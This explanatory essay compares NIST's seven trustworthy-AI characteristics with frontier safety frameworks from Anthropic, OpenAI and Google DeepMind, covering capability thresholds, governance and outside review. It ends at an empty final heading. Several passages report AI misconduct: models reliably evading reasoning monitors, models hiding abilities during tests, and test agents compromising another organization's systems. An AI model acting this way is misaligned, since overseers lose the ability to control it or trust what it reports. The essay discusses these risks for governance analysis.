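# Why frontier AI safety frameworks cover catastrophic risks and leave out much of what NIST calls trustworthy AI

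## What are NIST's seven characteristics, and what is a frontier framework?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the US Department of Commerce that writes technical standards and guidance. In January 2023 it published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guide to managing the risks of AI that describes trustworthy AI by seven characteristics, including reliability, privacy and fairness. Later that year, some of the companies that build the most advanced AI models began to publish policies for finding and limiting the most serious dangers of their own models, such as help with making a biological weapon or mounting a large cyberattack. These policies have various names, but the general term is "frontier framework", and "frontier" is the industry's word for its most capable models.

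Both kinds of document deal with AI risks, but a company could follow its frontier framework fully without addressing much of NIST's list. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether this is a sensible division of labor or leaves nobody responsible for some harms.

### What the AI RMF is for

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST spent 18 months developing it with more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and is now revising it. The framework is voluntary and meant for organizations of any size in any sector. NIST addresses it to "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in the life of an AI system, including developers who train models and deployers, such as hospitals or banks, that put them to use.

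NIST defines risk by the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. It counts harm to individuals, groups, organizations, society, the environment and the planet, so it covers both a wrongly refused mortgage and a national blackout. Under the four functions NIST proposes, an organization governs (it sets up roles, procedures and a culture of attention to risk), maps the risks of a system in its context, measures them, and manages them. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reprints the chapter on these functions as *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). In it, NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist and lets users select the categories that suit their resources.

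NIST sets no threshold for tolerable risk and lets each organization decide how much to accept, within the laws and professional rules that already apply to it.

### The seven characteristics

The definitions come from NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which takes several of them from international standards. The everyday examples below are illustrations.

NIST's first characteristic is *valid and reliable*. Validating a system means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST treats accuracy and robustness under the same heading. A tool that turns doctors' dictation into written prescriptions is valid if tests on real dictation show that it gets the drug and dose right, and reliable if it still does so in its third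 year of service.

A *safe* system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. For example, a car's automatic braking system should stop the car for a pedestrian and warn the driver when a sensor fails. The definition covers harm on any scale, even a single broken wrist, but NIST says risks of serious injury or death need the most urgent attention.

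*Secure and resilient* also combines two properties. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system against unauthorized access and use. Resilience is the ability to withstand unexpected events and return to normal, or at least to fail gracefully. NIST lists data poisoning, which is tampering with the examples a model learns from, and the theft of models or training data among common security concerns. A bank's chatbot is secure if a stranger cannot trick it into revealing a customer's balance, and resilient if it passes customers to staff when the account database goes down instead of inventing figures.

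In its passage on *accountable and transparent* systems, NIST does not quite define accountability, but connects it with people's roles and with redress for those a system has harmed. It defines transparency more clearly, as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, including those who don't know they are doing so. If a landlord's screening software turns down a prospective tenant, transparency means that she can find out that software scored her application, and accountability means that somebody has to answer for the score.

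The same tenant can illustrate *explainable and interpretable*. NIST uses explainability to mean the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability to mean the meaning of its output in light of its purpose. In NIST's scheme, the tenant learns what happened through transparency (software rejected her). She learns how through explainability (the score combines income, debts and rental history). She learns why through interpretability, and the reason might be an old eviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. AI researchers often use "interpretability" for the study of a neural network's inner workings, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability.

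A *privacy-enhanced* system helps protect human autonomy, identity and dignity. NIST is concerned with freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's control over what others learn about them. AI adds its own danger because it can infer private facts from data that looked harmless. A supermarket's loyalty app could invade a customer's privacy without a data breach by working out from a change in her shopping that she is pregnant and sending diaper coupons to her family's address.

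The last characteristic is *fair, with harmful bias managed*. For NIST, fairness includes equality and equity, and NIST acknowledges that standards of fairness are hard to define and vary by culture and application. It distinguishes systemic bias, which can be present in datasets, organizations' practices and the wider society; computational and statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative samples; and human-cognitive bias, which affects how people interpret a system's output. All three can arise without any intent to discriminate. For example, a résumé sorter trained on a company's past hires, most of them men, may score women lower. Correcting the scores would not necessarily make the sorter fair, because a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. Deaf applicants, for instance, may face a video interview without captions at the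 next stage.

### How the characteristics depend on each other

In NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics, "valid and reliable" forms the base because NIST regards it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. If the prescription tool gets doses wrong, for example, protecting privacy won't make it trustworthy. "Accountable and transparent" appears as a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them. NIST points out that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is.

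NIST also writes that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It calls highly secure but unfair systems undesirable, along with accurate systems that nobody can interpret. But in the same passage, it acknowledges that the seven characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, that some matter more than others in a given situation, and that improving one can weaken another.

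These statements fit together only if the weakest characteristic means the weakest of those that matter for the use in hand. Fairness matters little for software that schedules pump maintenance, but it is central for the résumé sorter. This reading works well for a product with one job. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, since customers may use the same model for résumés, prescriptions and pump maintenance. Anyone who wants to judge the model itself by NIST's standard must either consider all seven characteristics in advance or leave much of the judgment to the deployers. NIST notes that organizations developing an AI system often do not know how others may use it, and it makes all the actors jointly responsible for deciding whether and how to use AI.

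### Catastrophe in the AI RMF

None of the seven characteristics refers to catastrophe by name, but NIST addresses it in the chapter *Framing Risk* (2023), under risk prioritization. There it gives catastrophic risks as one example of when the risk from a system is unacceptable. Although its guide is voluntary, NIST writes that in such cases development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed".

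The same sentence also gives as examples significant negative impacts that are imminent and severe harms that are already occurring, so NIST does not limit the halt to catastrophic risks. On a natural reading, a company whose benefits software is cutting off thousands of eligible families has as much reason to stop as a company whose model might help someone start an epidemic.

The passage does not define "catastrophic", however, or give developers a test for whether such a risk is present. The developer decides that, using a risk tolerance it also sets. While NIST was still drafting version 1.0, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) recommended in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that it include factors for catastrophic risk, arguing that some AI systems could cause events with very severe consequences for whole societies.

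### How frontier frameworks began

The research organization METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier framework in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first company to adopt one. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The list includes Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Naver and G42.

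The companies did not present these documents as the whole of their work on risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explains in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that many developers already had policies for a broad range of risks. The frameworks added a layer of scrutiny for the most severe and large-scale ones. Anthropic describes its own policy in similar terms, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, by which it means the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". (California has since made it a legal duty for large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.)

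According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks must also deal with capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. Ordinary risk management relies heavily on experience. An insurer, for example, prices fire coverage by counting past fires. Developers have no past chatbot-assisted epidemics to count, and waiting for the first one would mean acting too late. Most of the companies therefore base their rules on what a model can do, so that the rules apply before anyone is harmed.

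### How a frontier framework works

A developer first names a danger and works out how it could happen. It asks who might use the model to do great damage, what they could not do without it, and which of the model's abilities would make that possible. The most common dangers in the policies METR compared are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to monitor it.

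The developer uses the path to disaster to set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that calls for stronger precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The wording is fairly precise about who receives the help but less so about how much help is "significant", which someone at the company has to judge.

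Developers then test their models, usually before release and in many cases also during training and after release. Testers can easily underestimate a model's abilities if they prompt it clumsily or withhold tools that an attacker would have. For that reason, seven of the twelve companies say they intend to draw out a model's full abilities when they evaluate it.

When a model nears a threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place, mostly of two kinds. The first is security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's controls. Eleven of the twelve policies include such measures. The second kind, which all twelve include, applies to deployment, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or restricting who may use its most dangerous abilities. Nine companies have set conditions for halting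 deployment if the safeguards are not ready in time, and eight have set conditions for halting development.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and identifies two thresholds. Crossing the first shows that a model could enable extreme harm if the company released it without further protection. The second is a judgment about whether the risk remaining with protections in place is low enough to release the model or continue training it. A model can therefore stay above the first threshold permanently and still be sold, if its protections reduce the risk enough.

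### An example: OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI released such a model in September 2026. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two capability levels in the company's rules. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before a High model is deployed. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

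A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it has either of these abilities. It can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real-world systems and build working attacks of every severity that exploit them, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish when the user gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model called Astra. Without waiting for proof, it tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls. By 1 September, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path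 to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections, and that only a small group of testers would at first have access for advanced cybersecurity work. Two days later the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating.

The threshold had real effects, but it is hard to say exactly how large they were because some of the delay had a separate cause. Agents running an OpenAI cybersecurity test had compromised another organization's systems, and the company paused certain training for two weeks afterward. OpenAI still released the model, despite its Critical rating, 27 days after the first warning. The company had written the threshold itself and also decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

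A company can also revise its own framework. In mid-August, with Astra still in preparation, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework, and that it would revise the document. Anthropic has already made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be right, but it means that commitments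 in these documents are weaker than they first appear.

### Two different purposes

NIST wrote a method for any organization and any harm, and the organization using it has to decide how much risk is too much. In a frontier framework, one company makes that decision about a few harms and states what it will do when a model comes close to causing them.

If a staffing agency built a résumé sorter on GPT-6 Astra and followed the AI RMF, it would ask who the applicants are and how the sorter might treat them unfairly, measure its errors for different groups, and choose a level of error it could defend. NIST does not set that level. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI checks the same model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. It has found one of them at the Critical level, and the safeguards it added apply whether the customer sorts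 résumés or writes software. But none of the framework's thresholds covers a sorter that marks women down. That problem is left to the agency, OpenAI's other policies, or the law, and may not be addressed at all.

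## Which of the seven characteristics do frontier frameworks cover?

Frontier frameworks cover four of NIST's seven characteristics, but almost always only where a catastrophe is possible. They leave out validity and reliability, privacy, and fairness. The table compares NIST's list with the current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Characteristic | Result | Closest provision |
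|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Absent | Checks that tests of dangerous abilities are sound |
| Safe | Only for catastrophic risks | Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research |
| Secure and resilient | Covered at OpenAI; elsewhere only for catastrophic risks | Protection of model weights and, at OpenAI, of customer data |
| Accountable and transparent | Only for catastrophic risks | Responsible officers, public risk reports, some outside review |
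| Explainable and interpretable | Only for catastrophic risks | Inspection of models for signs of deception |
| Privacy-enhanced | Absent | Security of stored personal data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Absent | None |

Companies revise these documents often, so the versions matter. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fourth revision since a complete rewrite in February. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. The latest, version 3.1 (Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), came out on 17 April.

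OpenAI has two documents. Its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, contains the company's own rules, which it said in August it would revise. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

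*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had in place in 2025.

OpenAI lists NIST's AI RMF among the standards that inform its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI seems to have taken only the procedure from NIST (identify a risk, analyze it, decide whether to accept it), since the seven characteristics do not appear in the document.

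### Validity and safety

Validity and reliability form the base of NIST's diagram, but poor performance can count in a model's favor under a frontier framework. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google accepts the risk of developing and deploying a model if it reaches none of the capability levels that could lead to severe harm. A model that got half of all drug doses wrong could easily pass this test. Google would presumably not sell such a model to hospitals, but for reasons unrelated to the framework.

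The companies worry about the validity of their own tests. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it. Google gives models extra tools and computing power during tests, and sets "alert thresholds" that a model should cross before it reaches a dangerous level. These precautions help a developer measure dangerous abilities accurately, but they don't show whether the model's prescriptions are right when a hospital uses it.

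Safety is the frameworks' main subject, but they set a much higher threshold for harm than NIST, whose definition covers an injury as minor as one person's broken wrist. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses "severe harm", and the company's examples are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Anthropic declines to adopt any legal definition in its policy and uses "catastrophic" in what it calls the word's plain meaning.

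The companies also disagree about which dangers to include. Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could carry out sabotage where people rely on them heavily, and for the automation of research. OpenAI and Google have separate thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not. Google also has one for harmful manipulation.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to the company's rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. A year later, OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" as one of four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI wrote that document to meet legal requirements, which is probably why manipulation returned. OpenAI has described tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for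 the other three categories but not for manipulation. It believes that, for manipulation, monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

Two provisions extend partway to smaller harms. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes actions by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, and a single theft is far less harmful than 50 deaths. Google's April revision introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may arise before a model reaches the more dangerous critical levels. So far these apply only to weapons, AI research and misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend). A model that mistakenly gave one patient a fatal dose would be hard to fit under any of these headings.

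### Security of models and privacy of people

Of the seven characteristics, the frameworks cover security most fully. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect the weights of models that can automate research to roughly SL4, a level on a scale devised by the research organization RAND. It also recommends controls on a company's own staff, including the chief executive. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, may require several people to approve access to them, and by default restricts what a running model can send out of its isolated environment. Google chooses the level of security according to how dangerous the model is.

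OpenAI's security program also covers training data and customer data, whether or not their theft could lead to a catastrophe. Its round-the-clock incident response team provides some of what NIST calls resilience. On this one characteristic, a frontier framework comes close to covering NIST's full definition.

OpenAI calls this its "Information Security and Privacy Program", and it does address privacy to some extent, since one of the standards it follows, ISO 27701, covers the management of personal data. But the program appears in the framework only under security, as a way to protect the company's assets from unauthorized access, disclosure or compromise. That should stop a thief from reading a user's conversations. It does not settle whether OpenAI should have kept the conversations, whether a family agreed to the use of its photographs as training data, or what a model may infer about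 people, as when the supermarket app guesses from securely stored data that a customer is pregnant.

In Anthropic's policy, personal privacy appears only as one reason the company may redact parts of a public risk report. That is reasonable protection for an employee named in an account of an incident, for example, but it doesn't protect people who use the model or people whom others use it to watch.

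The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, notes that frontier frameworks put less emphasis on surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. Both are privacy harms in NIST's sense. A man can use an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a colleague without any breach of the developer's weights or customer records. Neither surveillance nor such images appear among the risk categories of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

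### Explainability

NIST wants a tenant rejected by a landlord's software to be able to learn why. Frontier developers also want explanations, but for their own inspectors. Anthropic plans to use interpretability research when it checks its models for harmful tendencies. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and refers to this monitoring when it defines its risk tiers for loss of control. In the middle tier, a model can reliably evade the monitoring. In the highest tier, the monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is still under human control.

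These methods are for detecting deception, such as a model hiding an ability during a test. Similar techniques might one day show why a model gave a tenant a low score, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not promise the tenant an explanation in their frameworks.

### Fairness

None of the three companies' frameworks lists discrimination among the risks it covers or makes a commitment on fairness. The closest category is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines to include election interference and the undermining of democratic processes. That protects citizens as voters but would not help a woman whose résumé a hiring system had marked down. Among the other companies with frameworks, NVIDIA and Cohere come closest to being exceptions.

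In principle, Google and OpenAI have left room to add fairness later. Google says it continues to assess whether severe risks could arise in other areas. OpenAI's general definition, "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", is broad enough to include discrimination on a very large scale. If thousands of employers screened applicants with the same model and it marked women down at all of them, the total harm would be severe by any ordinary standard. But OpenAI's examples of severe harm involve a single incident. When a small disadvantage is repeated across a million job applications, no one event would make it obvious. Neither company has so far added a category for this kind of harm.

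### Who answers for catastrophic risks

The frameworks contain a good deal of accountability, so it doesn't belong on the list of missing characteristics. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and reviews major contracts. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and some that only its staff use. In it, the company must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

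Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone. The company argues for eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong and includes a review by Claude, its own model.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is good enough and what to do about the models it covers. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. The company may argue that it can go ahead because other developers' models already pose much the same danger. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. A company can use it to excuse almost anything its competitors are doing, and Anthropic requires the board and the trust to approve the report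 when the argument plays a major role.

Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. A complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member. A fuller version of these rules, published in March (Anthropic, 2026), also lets employees make informal inquiries. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

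OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee the risks, responsible for complying with the EU code. Important changes to the framework go to both the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and OpenAI Ireland's directors, and the company must publish its reasons for the changes within 30 days. It also reviews the framework at least once a year and reports certain incidents to the authorities.

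Google added a section on governance and accountability to its safety framework in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Most of this accountability is internal, with staff answering to executives and executives to directors. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy illustrates what that can and can't achieve. The company admitted several lapses, including finishing one set of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its testers would not have to rush.

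The change may well have improved the tests, but Anthropic also missed its own deadline, decided that this did not matter much, and gave itself a longer one. Outsiders know about it because Anthropic, to its credit, chose to publish it, but they had no power to object.

### Outside review

Anthropic says it wants independent experts to review its Risk Reports in full and publish their comments, a practice it calls an experiment. Its policy requires such a review only when two conditions are met: the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. Company leaders or its trust decide whether the second condition is met. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing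 organization nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside review published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the August report and other confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had trouble reaching that view.

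Readers also have trouble checking METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying that the information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what kinds of evidence it saw, but they can't check much of the rest.

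Five days after METR's two publications, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its investor prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). One way to meet this threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before the announcement, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, although it was uncertain.

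Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The difference could matter for accountability because the policy requires a review when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but no current model has, a strict reader could argue that no review is required yet. Anthropic has not relied on that reading so far, and METR's review came before the determination that might have made one compulsory.

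The company has gone beyond its written policy in another way. Anthropic's chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators have begun working at the company with access similar to that of employees. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators. Until it does, a company that invites them in can presumably end the arrangement.

### Redress for the people affected

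NIST connects accountability with redress, but the frameworks offer almost no redress. Suppose the software that rejected the tenant ran on an OpenAI model. She may not know whose model scored her. If she did, she could complain through a support ticket or a reporting form, both of which OpenAI counts among the ways it learns of possible safety incidents. Staff would then decide whether her case qualified as an incident and how serious it was. OpenAI's framework gives her no right to a reply, a correction or compensation.

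Anthropic's reporting process is for its own staff. An employee who believes the company skipped a step in its assessment of biological weapons has a protected way to report it, but the policy gives the tenant no equivalent.

Even people harmed by a risk within scope gain no claim to a remedy from these documents. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, OpenAI would investigate the cause, try to contain the damage and report the incident to the authorities where the law required it, but the hospital's patients would have to look elsewhere for a remedy. The developers are accountable to their directors, to some regulators and, through their public reports, to anyone who reads them. They are not accountable to the people they might harm in the way that matters most to those people, because the frameworks don't oblige anyone to put things right.

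### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to do. They turned established practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them (with security measures, for example) and governing the process. One researcher drafted the scores for the first three groups and another drafted those for governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency.

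A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The table shows results for the seven largest developers in the study and the median for all twelve.

| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
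| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

Cohere came last, with 8%. These scores are low, but the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, one that other industries took decades to reach. A fairer comparison may be with what AI companies have already achieved. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

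The governance scores suggest that Anthropic's accountability provisions are unusual. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, while the median was zero. Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account, because so many of the promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether they have been kept.

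Some companies do better on particular points than their totals suggest. Meta had the highest score for working out how a danger could become a disaster. Its framework includes concrete scenarios, such as an automated attack on a company network that follows the best security practices. xAI came second on the same point. But xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public document describing the model and its tests, after promising in its framework to share the results of its evaluations. A draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber evaluations. The final version, published in August 2025, a month after the model, omitted the thresholds.

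The study has several weaknesses, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly. They also checked whether a promise existed without judging its quality. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, before the rewrite that introduced Risk Reports and weakened its commitment to pause, so the score doesn't apply to the current text.

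The study suggests four risk domains for a framework to cover: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and automated AI research. The list does not include discrimination or loss of privacy, which NIST's characteristics address. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four domains, and its framework has no commitment on fairness.

Stelling and colleagues also scored companies on whether they explained why they had left out a risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%. The unexplained omissions they mention are manipulation and certain kinds of loss of control. The researchers criticize the companies for vague promises, weak oversight and failing to look for unknown dangers, but they largely agree with the companies about which known dangers a frontier framework should cover.

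## How do developers decide which risks belong in a frontier framework?

Developers include a risk in their frontier frameworks only if it meets a few conditions. The model must make the risk worse, someone must be able to explain how the harm could happen, and the harm must be very large and either sudden or irreversible. Help with a biological weapon meets all of these conditions. Biased hiring software meets some of them, but its harm is spread across many people and many months. The conditions also leave a lot to judgment, and companies that apply similar ones have disagreed about whether to include manipulation.

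### Four features of a frontier risk

The Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members' frameworks and described four features that make a risk suitable for one.

*Heightened marginal risk* means that the model makes harm easier to cause than it already is with existing tools, such as search engines. A chatbot adds a great deal of risk if it guides a beginner through work that previously took a well-funded state program, but none if it only repeats the chemistry in a library book.

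The Forum uses *severity and scale* to mean severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It acknowledges that developers have no shared standard figure. For comparison, it cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in damage.

*Credibility* requires a believable path from the model to the disaster, but the path doesn't have to be likely. A remote chance of an epidemic can count because the harm would be so large. The Forum also warns developers against speculating too much, but this advice is hard to follow when, by the Forum's own account, developers have little evidence about how these harms would come about.

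The Forum's remaining feature, *velocity and irreversibility*, describes harm that happens immediately or may be impossible to reverse. Such harm typically comes without enough warning for a developer to respond.

The Forum calls frameworks "especially valuable" for risks that share these features and suggests using the features to judge newly discovered risks. It doesn't say that a company must leave out a risk with only three of them.

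Developers use threat modeling to look for ways AI could lead to disaster. Analysts may start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI could help cause it. Or they may start with a model's abilities and ask how someone could misuse them. They use forecasts, expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared the companies' policies in late 2025, Meta starts by defining catastrophic outcomes. It then maps the paths that could lead to them and looks for scenarios in which a model would be enough to complete the path. This approach suits the search for disasters, but it is unlikely to lead a team to consider the risks of a résumé sorter.

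### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sets a stricter test in its Preparedness Framework. It was still using the April 2025 version when it assessed Astra in September 2026, although most of the document dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under the current version, OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category", with regular tests and thresholds that call for safeguards, if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

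1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm would reach the company's definition of "severe", which involves thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new*: existing tools without frontier AI could not produce the outcome at that scale, for that cost, or in the hands of that kind of attacker. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline.
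5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the severe harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

A risk must meet all five criteria, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also describes them this way. The fifth can be met in either of two ways, so a sudden harm qualifies even if people can later repair it. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable. Neither Meta nor the Forum requires it to be measurable.

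A developer's criteria can exclude even a catastrophic risk. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its Tracked Categories to its Research Categories, which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet its five criteria for tracking. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, and said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. For Research Categories, OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests and lists possible responses, but it sets no High or Critical thresholds.

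The same revision shows how much judgment the criteria require. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own Tracked Category because a rapid acceleration in AI abilities could have severe, "hard-to-predict" consequences. It put autonomous replication, in which a model survives and gathers resources on its own, among the Research Categories because the threat models were not yet mature enough. A reasonable person could have sorted the two differently, since uncertainty about the consequences of self-improvement did not stop OpenAI from tracking it.

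OpenAI calls the whole process a "holistic risk assessment". If it finds that a capability poses a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide" to put that capability in one of the two kinds of category, but it does not commit to doing so. The company draws on outside researchers, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government, but an internal group of its leaders reviews and approves the threat models.

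Other developers have published less about their choices. Google said it chose its risk areas based on early research into which were most likely to lead to severe harm. The Future of Life Institute found no formal method for choosing risk areas in the September 2025 version of Google's framework. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic described whom it consulted, including domain experts, forecasters and other companies.

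### Worse than what?

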